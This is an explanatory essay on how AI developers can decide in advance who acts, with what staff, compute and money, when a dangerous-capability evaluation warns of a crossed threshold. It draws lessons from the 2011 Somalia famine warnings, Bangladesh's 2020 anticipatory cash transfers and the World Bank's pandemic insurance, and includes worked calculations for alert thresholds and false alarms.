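# Deciding in Advance Who Acts, and With What Resources, When an AI Capability Warning Comes

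## What has to be settled before a warning comes

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, test those models for dangerous abilities such as helping someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. A dozen of them have published promises about what they will do when a test gives a bad result. To prepare for that, a company has to decide in advance who will make the decision, how long that person will have, which staff, money and computing power will go to the work, and what happens if time runs out first. Governments and relief agencies have struggled with the same questions over famines and floods for much longer, and AI companies can learn from them.

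In an invented case, the evaluation team at a developer reports at four on a Friday afternoon that a new model may have crossed the company's threshold for cyberattack capability. The model broke into two of five simulated company networks without human help, which no earlier model had managed. The launch is due at ten on Tuesday morning, ninety hours away, and the head of the team thinks that repeating the tests properly would take a week. The security engineers who could tighten access to the model are all busy with the launch, and the product team has booked the spare computing power.

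It is unclear who must decide whether the launch goes ahead on Tuesday. The evaluation team can report its findings but has no authority over the release. The product lead has that authority but also has a target to meet. The chief executive could overrule both but is on a flight until Saturday. Unless somebody cancels the launch, it will go ahead as scheduled, and that could end badly even if nobody is reckless.

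### Evaluations, thresholds and if-then commitments

An evaluation tests what a model can do, or tends to do, to inform a safety decision. A capability threshold is a described level of dangerous ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. Some safeguards restrict how the model is used. The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, monitors what users ask for, or limits who gets access. Other safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who steals them can undo the refusal training. Developers need to keep testing because new abilities can appear unexpectedly. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has compared this to a car industry in which any new car might have a rocket boost.

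Under an if-then commitment, a developer must have safeguards Y in place if its model has capability X, and will delay release or further development when it needs time to put them there. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by Holden Karnofsky, works through one example in detail. The "if" is a tripwire, which evaluations are meant to detect. It is met when the model can advise a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance (Karnofsky suggests more than 10%) of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He has in mind somebody with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. The "then" is that the developer may release the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined person from getting such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain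 the weights. A developer that cannot do this should neither release the model nor keep it.

Nobody can test for that condition directly, because the test would require novices to make weapons. Developers use easier substitutes. Some are laboratory tasks with harmless materials, but far more are sets of questions about chemistry or biology, which cost less to run. These easier tests are more useful for ruling out the dangerous ability than for confirming it. If a model does badly after skilled people have tried to get its best performance, it is probably a long way from the threshold. But a model that does well may have the ability, or may have memorised the answers to similar questions in training.

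So as models improve, the inexpensive tests stop providing reassurance, and the decision-maker receives a report that the team cannot rule the capability out. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several developers in 2025 whose new models either set off early-warning alerts or left them unable to rule out that further testing would show a threshold had been crossed. Those developers applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. The "may have crossed" wording of the Friday report is therefore realistic, and a plan that starts only when the evidence is conclusive would often start too late.

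The idea of such commitments took shape in 2023. An early version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* credited a framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals were developing. ARC Evals was the testing group at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and later became the independent organisation METR. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defined a responsible scaling policy as one that specifies the level of capability a developer can handle safely with its present protections, and the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to keep deploying or scaling up until those protections improve. Karnofsky worked with METR on the public case for the idea. Anthropic published its policy that September, and the UK government, in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), encouraged other developers to publish theirs before the AI safety summit it was hosting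 in November.

METR thought from the beginning that voluntary commitments would not contain the risks adequately, and presented them as a first step that worried companies could take on their own. The Carnegie Endowment primer takes the same view a year later. It also concedes a more basic difficulty, which is that companies are preparing for models that do not exist yet, and the thresholds people choose today may look misguided in a year or two. This objection has some force against particular thresholds and tests, but much less against settling who decides and who is on call, because a company can name a person and reserve a team without knowing which capability will surprise it.

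### What developers have published

A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to safeguards and decisions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve in December 2025, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The count is based on the versions in force then, and companies revise these documents often.

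All twelve policies describe safeguards on deployment, some form of accountability, and a way of updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of the weights. Nine set capability thresholds, and nine address when or how often the company will run evaluations. Only seven express an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing, without which a test can miss a dangerous ability. METR's list of common elements has no heading for staff or money held in reserve, or for a deadline on the decision itself. Some companies may still have made such arrangements, since the list includes only features that METR identified as shared.

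*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The study acknowledges that low scores may be natural in such a young field. A framework could also lose marks for omitting things that matter more to an airline than to an AI company. The study's criticism of vague commitments is harder to dismiss, because people reinterpret vague commitments under pressure. Bengio and colleagues found little outside assessment, and no standard external audit, of whether the companies do what they have written.

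Many of these documents exist because companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. The British and South Korean governments announced the first sixteen signatories on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists them, including firms from China and the United Arab Emirates as well as America and Europe. Four more joined later, according to METR. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. In December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks.

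The sixth of the eight clauses in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, bears most directly on preparation. It commits signatories to keep to the first five clauses, including by reviewing their internal governance and "assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to do so". Those five clauses cover assessing risks, setting thresholds, choosing safeguards, deciding what to do when a model reaches a threshold, and investing in the ability to do all of this. Twenty companies have therefore accepted in principle that a threshold needs people and resources behind it. *Overview of the Code of Practice*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes a similar duty for signatories to the European Union's code of practice for AI models. However, the Seoul clause does not define "sufficient" or give a date by which the resources must be ready.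 A company could satisfy its wording with an organisation chart and still have no engineer available when a warning comes.

### Plan, decision and finance

Economists who study natural disasters have a more exact account of what preparation involves. *Dull Disasters?* (Clarke and Dercon, 2016) examines why relief for droughts, earthquakes and epidemics so often comes late, even though governments and the public are generous once they see the suffering. It traces the delays to a recurring ambiguity about who is in charge of planning for an extreme event and paying for its consequences. Appeals for money begin after the disaster, and agencies then negotiate over who does what while people wait. Clarke and Dercon argue that three things should be in place beforehand: a coordinated plan that everyone has agreed to, a fast way of making decisions based on evidence, and finance on standby to carry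 out the plan.

For an AI developer, the counterpart of the first is a response plan, a written list of the actions, people, resources and deadlines that a warning sets in motion. In the Friday case, it would name the decision owner, the person or body that must make the decision and answer for it, and a deputy in case that person is unreachable. It would also say which access controls the engineers tighten first and who tells waiting customers. The departments concerned have to agree to the plan before a warning comes. Clarke and Dercon observe that everybody argues for coordination but nobody likes to be coordinated, and this probably applies to security, product and legal teams too.

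The decision process is harder to carry over. Clarke and Dercon want rules good enough that a response can begin without further political decisions. An evaluation result of the "cannot rule it out" kind needs judgement, and a rule that left no room for it would probably produce either constant false alarms or no alarms at all. A developer can still settle in advance what evidence the decision owner must see, the hour by which the decision is due, and what happens by default if that hour passes. A company might agree, for instance, that a result like Friday's postpones the launch until the decision owner has signed a written finding. If nobody decided, the model would then stay unreleased instead of going out by default, as it did in the invented case.

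Acting on a warning also takes money, though a rich AI company may well be shorter of specialist staff and computing power than of cash. The Carnegie Endowment primer quotes Anthropic as saying that several of its teams, including security, had to increase hiring greatly to have a reasonable chance of being ready with the safeguards its next capability level would require. Such hiring takes time. The lead time between the warning and when protection must be in place has to be long enough for the company to do whatever it has not already prepared, so reserving resources beforehand leaves less to do afterward.

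In *Planning for Disasters*, a presentation of the same ideas, Clarke and Dercon add a reason besides speed for reserving resources. They say a plan without money behind it is typically just an input to a highly charged renegotiation after the disaster. Finance already in place acts as a commitment device because it holds the parties to what they agreed. In the invented company, if the written plan relied on borrowing engineers from the launch, people would have to argue again on Friday evening about whether the launch could spare them. If those engineers already had a standing assignment to the response, the discussion could start with what they should do first.

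The comparison has limits. Nobody who stands to lose from a drought payment controls the rain, whereas an AI developer often designs the test, runs it, interprets the result and stands to lose from a bad one. Insurers can estimate the likelihood of a flood from past floods, but there is no comparable record for the arrival of dangerous AI capabilities. A relief plan takes effect after the shock, while an if-then commitment is supposed to prevent the harm. Clarke and Dercon confine their claims to natural events and decline to extend them in any simple way even to wars. Their scheme is useful for finding gaps in a company's preparations, but it is not evidence that a company that filled them would respond well.

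### Three decisions that people confuse

On Friday evening the people in the room have to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, whether the safeguards suffice, and whether to stop work. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others, though the people in the room would probably talk as if there were only one question, whether the model is safe to launch.

Judging whether a model has crossed the threshold is separate from judging whether its safeguards suffice. The first judgement rests on evaluations of the model's abilities. The second rests largely on red teaming, in which a dedicated team tries to get past the safeguards and approves them only if it fails. A model well over the threshold can therefore still be fit for release if its safeguards hold. Under OpenAI's framework, in the version that METR excerpts, a model that reaches the "High" level may be released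 once safeguards have sufficiently reduced the associated risk of severe harm. At the "Critical" level, the company also requires safeguards during development, whatever its plans for release.

Stopping work requires authority over people and budgets, and a halt can be partial. A company can hold back a launch and keep training the model. Of the twelve frameworks METR counted, six (those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) had conditions for halting both deployment and development. Naver, Amazon and xAI had them for deployment only, Magic and NVIDIA for development only, and Cohere for neither. A framework that mentions a halt may not make it automatic. The 2024 text of Google DeepMind's framework, quoted in the Carnegie Endowment primer, said that if a model reached an evaluation threshold before its safeguards were ready, the company would either put deployment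 or development on hold or adopt additional protocols, such as more precise early-warning tests.

The Seoul commitments cover the three decisions in separate clauses: thresholds in the second, safeguards in the third, and what happens when a model meets or exceeds a threshold in the fourth. The fourth clause includes the promise not to develop or deploy a model at all, which applies "in the extreme", when safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold. Crossing a capability threshold does not trigger that promise. But the text, in AGORA's copy, also lets companies define thresholds by capabilities, by estimates of risk or by the safeguards in place, so the decisions can still be confused. A model that has crossed a capability threshold stays across it however good the safeguards are. But if the threshold describes the risk that remains after safeguards, saying that a model is below it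 includes a judgement that the safeguards work. Two executives could both tell the board that the model is below the threshold and mean quite different things.

The three decisions also have different timelines. In the invented company, the evaluators need a week to determine whether the model crossed the threshold, and the red team cannot finish until it knows which safeguards to attack. The launch decision is still due at ten on Tuesday, so whoever is responsible for it must have the authority to postpone the launch before the other two decisions are made.

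## What famine, flood and pandemic warnings show

Like the invented company on its Friday evening, relief agencies have often had a credible warning but no agreement about who has to act on it. In Somalia in 2011 they had good forecasts, but nothing obliged anyone to respond. By contrast, in Bangladesh in 2020 the United Nations had agreed on a forecast trigger, a plan and funding before the river rose. The World Bank's pandemic insurance had money and a precise trigger when COVID-19 arrived, but it took more than three months to establish that the outbreak met the conditions.

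### Somalia: eleven months of warnings

Much of the Horn of Africa depends on short rains from October to December and longer rains from March to May. In August 2010 forecasters confirmed a La Niña, a cooling of the Pacific that often brings drought to the region, and began to warn of a food crisis. Save the Children and Oxfam's *A Dangerous Delay* (2012) describes what followed. The warnings became more urgent in November because forecasters expected the short rains to be poor. A regional working group on food security set up a task force, and in December it urged donors, the UN and charities to protect people's livelihoods before they needed more expensive lifesaving aid. The short rains then failed completely. On 15 March 2011 the forecasting service FEWS NET warned that parts of southern Somalia could face famine if the next rains were also bad. Those rains were bad too, and on 20 July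 the UN declared a famine in two regions of southern Somalia, about eleven months after the first forecasts.

Donors sharply increased funding for Somalia only after heavy media coverage in June and July 2011 and the famine declaration. In November 2010, the UN had appealed for $530 million, based on September assessments that did not take the forecasts into account. In the first six months of 2011, donors gave less to the Somalia appeal than in any of the three previous years. By August, the UN had raised its appeal to more than $1 billion.

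Aid agencies already treated an acute malnutrition rate of 15% as an emergency in August 2010, when the median rate in southern Somalia was 16%. The median reached 25% in January 2011 and 36% that August. Crossing the threshold made little practical difference because it did not release any money or require anyone to make a decision.

Save the Children and Oxfam cite an early estimate of 50,000 to 100,000 deaths across the Horn, more than half of them children under five. A later mortality study for FEWS NET and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization put the toll in southern and central Somalia alone at about 258,000. Nobody can say how many of these people earlier funding would have saved. Fighting made much of the area hard to reach, and the World Food Programme had no access to most of the places where famine struck. Save the Children and Oxfam think these obstacles made early action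 difficult but not impossible.

### Why nobody acted on the forecasts

Reviewers graded the accuracy of the main forecasts "very good" to "excellent". Field staff in the region had understood the danger by January or February 2011, but they could not persuade the superiors who controlled the funds. Save the Children and Oxfam suggest that those superiors feared the cost and embarrassment of being wrong, worried about undermining communities' own ways of coping, or had grown used to droughts that came almost every year. National governments often saw declaring an emergency as a sign of weakness. There was also no shared understanding of who should do what after a warning. The American aid agency USAID encouraged its partners to use triggers but left each to devise its own.

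The two charities include themselves in the criticism. Some agencies made the crisis a priority for the whole organisation as early as February, but Oxfam did so only at the end of June and Save the Children in early July.

Rob Bailey's *Managing Famine Risk* (2013), a report for the London think tank Chatham House, examined the political reasons why famine warnings often fail to prompt early action. Bailey told PreventionWeb's *Aid policy* that earlier research had concentrated on technical problems such as the quality of information and coordination between organisations. But early warning had improved dramatically over two or three decades, and in *Famine forecasting systems still failing to spur action* he asked why it was still so bad at producing preventive action. According to Rowling's summary in *Political risk deters action to avert famine* (2013), Bailey concluded that governments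 saw more political danger than reward in acting early.

This could happen without anyone being callous. An official who spends $50 million on a famine that never arrives has to explain where the money went, and would have to give much the same explanation if the spending had prevented the famine. An official who waits for the declaration acts at the same time as everybody else and can point to pictures on the news to justify the expense. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Managing Famine Risk in Africa* lists among Bailey's key findings that governments will change only if they expect a political reward for reducing the risk and a penalty for failing to. He also wanted decision-makers to be protected when an early response turned out to be unnecessary.

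These are informed interpretations, and nobody has tested them by comparing donors who were obliged to act with donors who were not. The Arab Spring, the earthquake in Japan and the global recession were also competing for attention and money in early 2011. But Save the Children and Oxfam point to similarly slow responses in the Sahel in 2005 and 2010 and in Kenya in 2005–06 and 2008–09, so it is hard to blame the delay mainly on that year's other crises.

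Places with money already set aside could at least begin sooner. Ethiopia used the 20% contingency budget in its national safety-net programme to extend help during the drought. The government of Puntland, an autonomous region in northern Somalia, announced a drought emergency in November 2010 and released reserve funds. Malnutrition in parts of Puntland still rose far above the emergency level. The reserve was too small for the crisis, and the outside help that might have added to it went largely to the south.

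Waiting also made the aid more expensive. In Niger in 2005, the World Food Programme's first deliveries in February cost $7 per person helped, and by August the cost was $23. In Harshin, Ethiopia, trucking a bare survival ration of water to 80,000 people for five months cost more than $3 million, while repairing all the broken local water schemes would have cost $900,000. Save the Children and Oxfam therefore recommended starting with "no regrets" steps, which cost little or are useful even if the drought never comes. While the forecast is still uncertain, an agency can assess its staffing needs, sign standing agreements with money-transfer companies and draft funding proposals. It can then spend more as a crisis becomes more likely.

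### The later droughts

Drought returned to the Horn in 2016–17 and again in 2020–22. The UN did not declare a famine in Somalia either time, though parts of the country came close in 2022. That is a better outcome than in 2011, but it does not show that the incentives Bailey described had changed, because the droughts differed in severity, food prices and access. Many people can also die without a famine being declared.

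By the second of these droughts, some relief money had a trigger attached. In what agencies call anticipatory action, they agree beforehand which forecast will release funds, what the funds will pay for and who will receive them. *Anticipatory action* (2022), by staff of the UN's humanitarian coordination office, OCHA, describes the schemes the office had been developing since 2019. Between July 2020 and June 2022, the pilots reached about 2.2 million people in Somalia, Ethiopia and Bangladesh. The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF), which pays for urgent relief, spent just over $60 million on them, less than 6% of its total spending in that period.

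Drought triggers are also harder to write than flood triggers, because droughts build slowly and the hunger that follows depends on prices, conflict and politics as well as rain. *Anticipatory action* cites work in Somalia that found it difficult to use food insecurity itself as the trigger, because a bad reading did not show which action would help most. Chatham House finds the same contrast between sudden and slow disasters, and says uncertain forecasts for slow ones can still delay action. Agencies worldwide released $111 million in 2024 from $248 million of pre-agreed funding, and reached 17 million people. Chatham House considers such schemes very effective against imminent hazards, but cites research that found little evidence they could do much to prevent serious protracted crises.

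### Bangladesh: cash before the flood

The Jamuna River in northern Bangladesh floods often, and forecasters can predict its flow well, so it was a good place to try paying people before a disaster. *The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UN's 2020 pilot worked and how it affected the households that received money.

The trigger had two stages, both tied to a single gauging station. The readiness stage gave about ten days' notice. It required the forecast chance of a flow seen about once in five years to be above 50% for three days in a row. The activation stage gave about five days' notice and was set at a water level 0.85 metres above the government's danger level of 19.5 metres.

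The readiness trigger was met on 4 July. The World Food Programme picked the districts most at risk, took the names of poor households from existing lists and began phoning them to check their details. It had aimed at 40,000 households and contacted 38,000. The activation trigger, met on 11 July, committed the programme to paying. On 14 July it sent the first payments to mobile-phone accounts, and more than half of the 23,434 households that were paid got their money that day. Forecasters expected the river to peak at the station on 17 July. Each payment was 4,500 taka, or about $53, roughly what a household spent on food in two weeks.

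That speed depended on work done before July. Normally, agencies write proposals and CERF reviews them only after a disaster. For the pilots, *Anticipatory action* explains, agencies submitted their applications and CERF approved them before the trigger was met. CERF also ring-fenced the money for the second stage so that it could not go to another emergency between the two triggers. Anticipation Hub's *Generating evidence on the impact of WFP's anticipatory cash transfers* calls this the fastest transfer in CERF's history. The cash reached people about 100 days earlier than in the 2019 floods.

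Moving funds from CERF to an agency and on to its partners can still take too long when there is only a week to act, so some activities are possible only if the agency can pay for them itself first. CERF also cannot fund preparations before a trigger is met, so someone else has to pay for them, including in years when no flood comes. In Bangladesh, the World Food Programme needed more time to verify some accounts and did not send the last payments until 30 July, after the peak at the station.

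Pople and colleagues could not assign the cash at random in the middle of an emergency, so they used an administrative accident to form a comparison group. To save time, the World Food Programme had contracted only bKash, one of Bangladesh's 16 mobile-payment companies. Households on the same lists and in the same villages got nothing if their bKash account was inactive or they used another company. The researchers compared 6,803 households selected for the transfer with 2,235 that missed out, surveying them by telephone 10 to 12 weeks later.

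The cash made a modest difference to several outcomes. Without it, 80% of households reported that their children had eaten at least three meals the day before, and the transfer raised this share by about four percentage points. Average life satisfaction, on a scale of 0 to 10, was 2.0 without the cash and about 2.4 with it. Recipients took 9% more steps to prepare for the flood, were 23% more likely to move their livestock to safety, and lost fewer assets. Adults' overall diet and borrowing did not differ significantly between the groups. After five months, adults in recipient households were eating better, but the gains in children's meals and life satisfaction had disappeared because the other households had caught up.

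In the group without the cash, 29% reported that an adult had gone a whole day without eating during the flood, and recipients were 62% less likely to report this. But the question was part of the smaller follow-up survey in December, so people were recalling events from five months earlier. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Dercon and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, also found a reduction but put it at 36%, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

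People with active bKash accounts may also have had other advantages. Recipients were slightly better educated, and the researchers had no pre-flood survey to compare incomes or wealth. The results changed little when the researchers looked only at people with no schooling, though some became statistically insignificant in the smaller sample. The study also cannot separate the effect of the money from the effect of the warning that came with it. An unexpected payment in flood season is itself a sign that a flood may be coming, and only 60% of the comparison group said they had received any early warning.

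A more important limit on generalising from Bangladesh is that the study compares early cash with no cash, not with the same cash a few weeks after the flood. Pople and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that the comparison group shows how people live during the months before ordinary aid arrives. They also tested whether each extra day of notice helped. Two outcomes seemed to improve, but neither result remained statistically significant after a correction for testing many outcomes at once, and they now call the finding exploratory. The 2024 version by Pople, Hill and colleagues, *The Importance of Being Early*, had included it in the abstract.

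The researchers also had ties to the pilot. OCHA helped to fund their work, and one of them, Stefan Dercon, had argued for agreeing on plans, decision rules and finance beforehand, an approach the pilot closely follows. However, they registered their analysis plan and reported the results that showed no effect. The study is good evidence that the arrangement can deliver money in time and that the money helps, but weaker evidence of how much the timing alone helps.

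### The World Bank's pandemic insurance

The 2014 Ebola epidemic showed how slowly governments raise money for an outbreak, so the World Bank launched the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility in 2016. It had a cash window for grants approved by a steering body and, from July 2017, an insurance window worth up to $425 million. The insurance came from swaps with insurers and from catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. Australia, Germany and Japan supported the facility, and donors paid $107.2 million in premiums.

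The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) sets out what had to happen before the insurance paid for a coronavirus:

- The outbreak had to reach at least 250 cases on a rolling count, and at least 250 deaths in countries that borrow from the Bank.
- At least 12 weeks had to pass from its start.
- Laboratory-confirmed cases had to exceed 20% of the total.
- More than one country had to have 20 or more deaths.
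- Cases in the borrowing countries had to be growing exponentially, as confirmed by an outside firm, AIR Worldwide.

Exponential growth was the last condition to be met, according to Euromoney's *Poorest countries finally set to get World Bank pandemic bond funds*, which dates the start of the outbreak to 31 December 2019. The 12-week waiting period therefore ended about 24 March 2020. The growth condition was first met on 31 March, but AIR Worldwide needed another week of data to confirm this, and its report is dated 16 April. The steering body allocated the money on 27 April. The waiting period took up 84 of the 118 days between the start of the outbreak and the allocation, and checking the growth figures took another 16. A looser growth condition could have saved two or three weeks at most, and the insurance would still have paid nothing for the first 12 weeks.

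The insurance paid $195.84 million, its maximum for a coronavirus, to 64 of the world's poorest countries. Each received between $1 million and $15 million. All the money had been transferred by 30 September, five months after the allocation and nine months after the outbreak began.

Criticism had started well before then. Pakistan Today reported that some of the bonds and swaps had failed to pay during the Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 and killed more than 2,000 people. The insurance was for outbreaks that crossed borders, so an epidemic largely inside one country did not qualify. *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response* (Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan, 2025) notes the complaints about the complicated trigger and the timing of the COVID-19 payment. The facility's rules also prevented it from paying for preparation.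 A country next to an outbreak could not receive anything until the disease had reached it, although money for screening and protective equipment might do the most good before then.

The Bank's main defence is that the insurance paid out early in the pandemic's spread through the countries it covered. When the conditions for payment were met, the poorest countries had reported 4,653 cases, or 0.62% of the world total. This argument has some force, since most of their reported cases came later. But reported cases depend on testing, which was scarce in the spring of 2020, and the last of the money arrived long after the conditions were met.

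The Bank also points out that the insurance paid out more than the donors had spent on premiums, but a single payout is little evidence of good value and no evidence of speed. A better argument is that people expected too much of the insurance, which was never meant to work alone. The World Bank's *Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility* describes it as a complement to much larger lending and grants. The cash window required a decision by the steering body but did not require exponential growth in cases, and it could transfer funds within days of approval. It paid $61.4 million towards two Ebola outbreaks in Congo in 2018 and 2019. In those outbreaks, a committee with money and discretion was more useful than an automatic rule.

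Madhav and colleagues still see a strong case for triggers. A trigger carries out a decision that people have in effect already made, so it works quickly and is harder to obstruct once political pressure builds. But they point out that data are scarce at the start of an outbreak, when containment is most likely to work, and that a yes-or-no or qualitative condition may then work better, such as whether a new virus is spreading steadily from person to person. The Bank's conditions relied on counts of cases and deaths, so they could be met only after many people had fallen ill.

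The Bank let the insurance expire in July 2020 and closed the facility in April 2021. The Pandemic Fund, a newer body, has taken a less mechanical approach. Its *Emergency Financing Procedures* (2025), which build on its experience with mpox, are meant to provide rapid and flexible money to fill gaps in the response to an outbreak.

### What each case had in place

| Case | Plan | Decision owner | Money | Trigger |
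|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somalia, 2010–11 | Agencies planned for scenarios in February 2011, but had no agreed division of tasks | None for the response as a whole | Mostly raised after the famine declaration | A malnutrition threshold with no action attached |
| Bangladesh, 2020 | Agreed before the flood | CERF approved the projects beforehand, and the World Food Programme made the payments | Approved beforehand, with the second stage ring-fenced | Two forecast stages, met on 4 and 11 July |
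| Pandemic insurance, 2020 | Set rules for payment, but countries' shares decided afterwards | A steering body allocated the money once an outside firm had confirmed the trigger | Up to $195.84 million for a coronavirus | Several conditions that all had to be met, confirmed in mid-April |

Bangladesh had all four and did best, but it also had the easiest problem. Rivers flood repeatedly, so the designers of a trigger can check old forecasts against what happened. AI developers have no such record, and they may not learn much after acting on a warning either. A flood comes whether or not anyone has sent cash, but if a company holds back a model and no attack follows, it cannot tell whether the delay prevented one. A cash payment also does some good even if the flood never arrives, because it helps a poor family buy food, whereas an unnecessary launch delay has no such benefit for the company.

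South Sudan may be a closer match for AI. OCHA decided against a formal flood trigger there because it lacked validated forecasts, but it still used the data it had to start work in the areas most at risk before the rains. An AI developer could similarly call in a team and release a reserved budget after a worrying evaluation, while leaving a person to decide whether to launch.

In the Somali case, the warnings were accurate, and better ones would probably not have helped much while nobody had a duty to respond. An AI company could have the same problem if its evaluators report to executives who are free to wait. It took more than two weeks just to confirm that the outbreak qualified for the pandemic insurance, whereas the company in the Friday example has only days.

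## Setting the trigger early enough

The company in the Friday example has only days because it didn't start preparing until a model might already have crossed the capability threshold. It could have set an alert threshold, a lower level at which people start preparing while they still have time to finish. How much lower the alert threshold should be depends on how often the company tests its models, how long it needs to decide and to build safeguards, and how quickly the models are improving.

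### From a test to a tripwire

A company cannot build a tripwire for everything a model might do. Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in December 2024, proposes criteria for choosing which capabilities should have one. The capability should be one that could plausibly lead to very great damage and might arrive fairly soon. The safeguards should be difficult enough to need planning, because easy ones don't require a formal commitment. The description of the capability should also help people design tests that can show a model lacks it. Breaking into hospital networks without human help would probably meet these criteria, but writing convincing spam probably wouldn't, because it would do too little damage.

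The evaluation team needs something to measure. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises how Google DeepMind tested for cyberattack ability. Some tests were capture-the-flag exercises, ranging from undergraduate to professional difficulty, in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Another eight challenges covered four skills attackers need: reconnaissance, developing tools, using them, and keeping the operation hidden. A company can use such scores as a tripwire only if it writes down which score triggers a response and what that response will be.

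"Cannot rule out" also needs a number. Suppose the invented company would consider a model dangerous if it could break into 5% of networks. A model with a true success rate of 45% would fail on all five simulated networks about one time in twenty, so five failures would not rule out a dangerous model. The team would need about sixty failures in a row to rule out a 5% success rate with 95% confidence. Friday's two successes in five attempts are compatible with a true rate between about 5% and 85%. These figures assume that the attempts are independent and that the simulated networks are a fair sample of real ones, and probably neither assumption is quite true.

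The company could therefore write that the ability is ruled out only if the model fails sixty attempts after skilled people have tried to get its best performance. Any other result, including an unfinished test, would count as "not ruled out" and start the response plan. Someone also has to certify the result, preferably someone whose pay and targets do not depend on the launch. That person would sign a finding about the model, and the decision owner would decide whether to launch.

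### Working out the lead time

Suppose a company tests its models every two months, takes one month to decide how to respond, and needs six months to put safeguards in place. In the worst case, its models cross the alert threshold the day after a test, and the team finds out two months later. The company then needs another seven months. It must therefore set the alert threshold low enough that its models cross it at least nine months before they reach the capability threshold.

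To convert nine months into a level of capability, the company needs an estimate of growth. If the measured capability doubles every D months, then over a lead time of L months it grows by a factor of 2^(L/D). So:

alert threshold = capability threshold × 2^(−L/D)

If capability doubles every four months, it doubles 2.25 times in nine months and grows about 4.8-fold, so the alert should be set at about 21% of the capability threshold. If it doubles every seven months, it grows about 2.4-fold in nine months, and the alert should be set at about 41%. If the threshold were completing intrusions that take a skilled person 40 hours, the alert would be set at intrusions that take about 8 hours in the first case and 16 in the second.

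| What the company does | Lead time | Alert level, 4-month doubling | Alert level, 7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests every 2 months, decides in 1, builds safeguards in 6 | 9 months | 21% | 41% |
| Same, but tests only every 6 months | 13 months | 11% | 28% |
| Same as the first row, but builds safeguards in 2 months | 5 months | 42% | 61% |

The last row shows a benefit of reserving staff and money. A company that can build its safeguards in two months can wait until its models are twice as capable before it sounds the alert, so it should have fewer false alarms.

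The calculation's weakest point is its assumption of steady growth. If the doubling time fell from four months to two after the company had set its alert at 21%, nine months of notice would shrink to four and a half. Growth can also be uneven even if the average rate is right. If a new model were five times as capable as its predecessor, results could go from just below the alert to above the capability threshold between two tests. The measure also has to be open-ended, like the length of a task, because a quiz score cannot keep doubling once it passes 50%.

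This also assumes that testers see everything the model can do. If they elicit only half of its real capability, the models are already one doubling ahead of the test results, and four of the nine months have passed. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It judged the risk of substantially underestimating its models to be low.

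Developers have tried to set such intervals and buffers. The first version of Google DeepMind's framework, published in 2024, aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power combined with improvements in algorithms) and after every three months of fine-tuning. Anthropic's first policy had a three-month interval and a sixfold buffer. The company finished one round of tests three days late and acknowledged that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer.

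Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains why the company gave up both rules in October 2024. The three-month interval had led teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality, so Anthropic replaced it with a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. It dropped the sixfold buffer because the science of evaluations was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. At ninefold growth a year, the rate the current policy uses as an illustration, a sixfold buffer would have lasted about ten months.

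Anthropic's objection also applies to the 21% and 41% above, which look more precise than they are. The arithmetic is still useful for finding an alert that is plainly too late. If capability doubles every four months, a company that needs nine months but sets its alert at 80% of the capability threshold has about six weeks, and no plausible correction to the growth rate would turn six weeks into nine months.

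If an alert comes late, the company may still avoid disaster by holding back the release until the safeguards are ready. But that delay may be long and expensive, which makes it harder to keep to. Holding back the release also doesn't stop someone from stealing the weights or prevent harm from the company's own use of the model.

### Weighing false alarms against missed ones

A low alert threshold gives more notice but will more often go off when nothing dangerous follows. Weather forecasters have a simple way of thinking about this, called the cost-loss rule. Acting costs an amount C whether or not harm was on its way. Doing nothing costs L if the harm comes, and if that has probability p, the expected loss is p × L. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when:

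p > C / L

Here L is only the loss that acting would avoid. If the safeguards would prevent half the damage, only that half counts.

In the Friday case, suppose postponing the launch to repeat the tests would cost $5 million and eliminate the chance of an attack that would cause $500 million of damage. The company should postpone if the chance of such an attack is above 1%. If the evaluators estimate that chance at 3%, the expected loss from launching is $15 million, three times the cost of the delay.

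Out of a hundred such delays, 97 would prevent no attack, but all hundred together would cost $500 million and prevent $1.5 billion of damage. An executive who has to defend each delay separately may find this hard to accept, much like the officials in Bailey's account of famine warnings.

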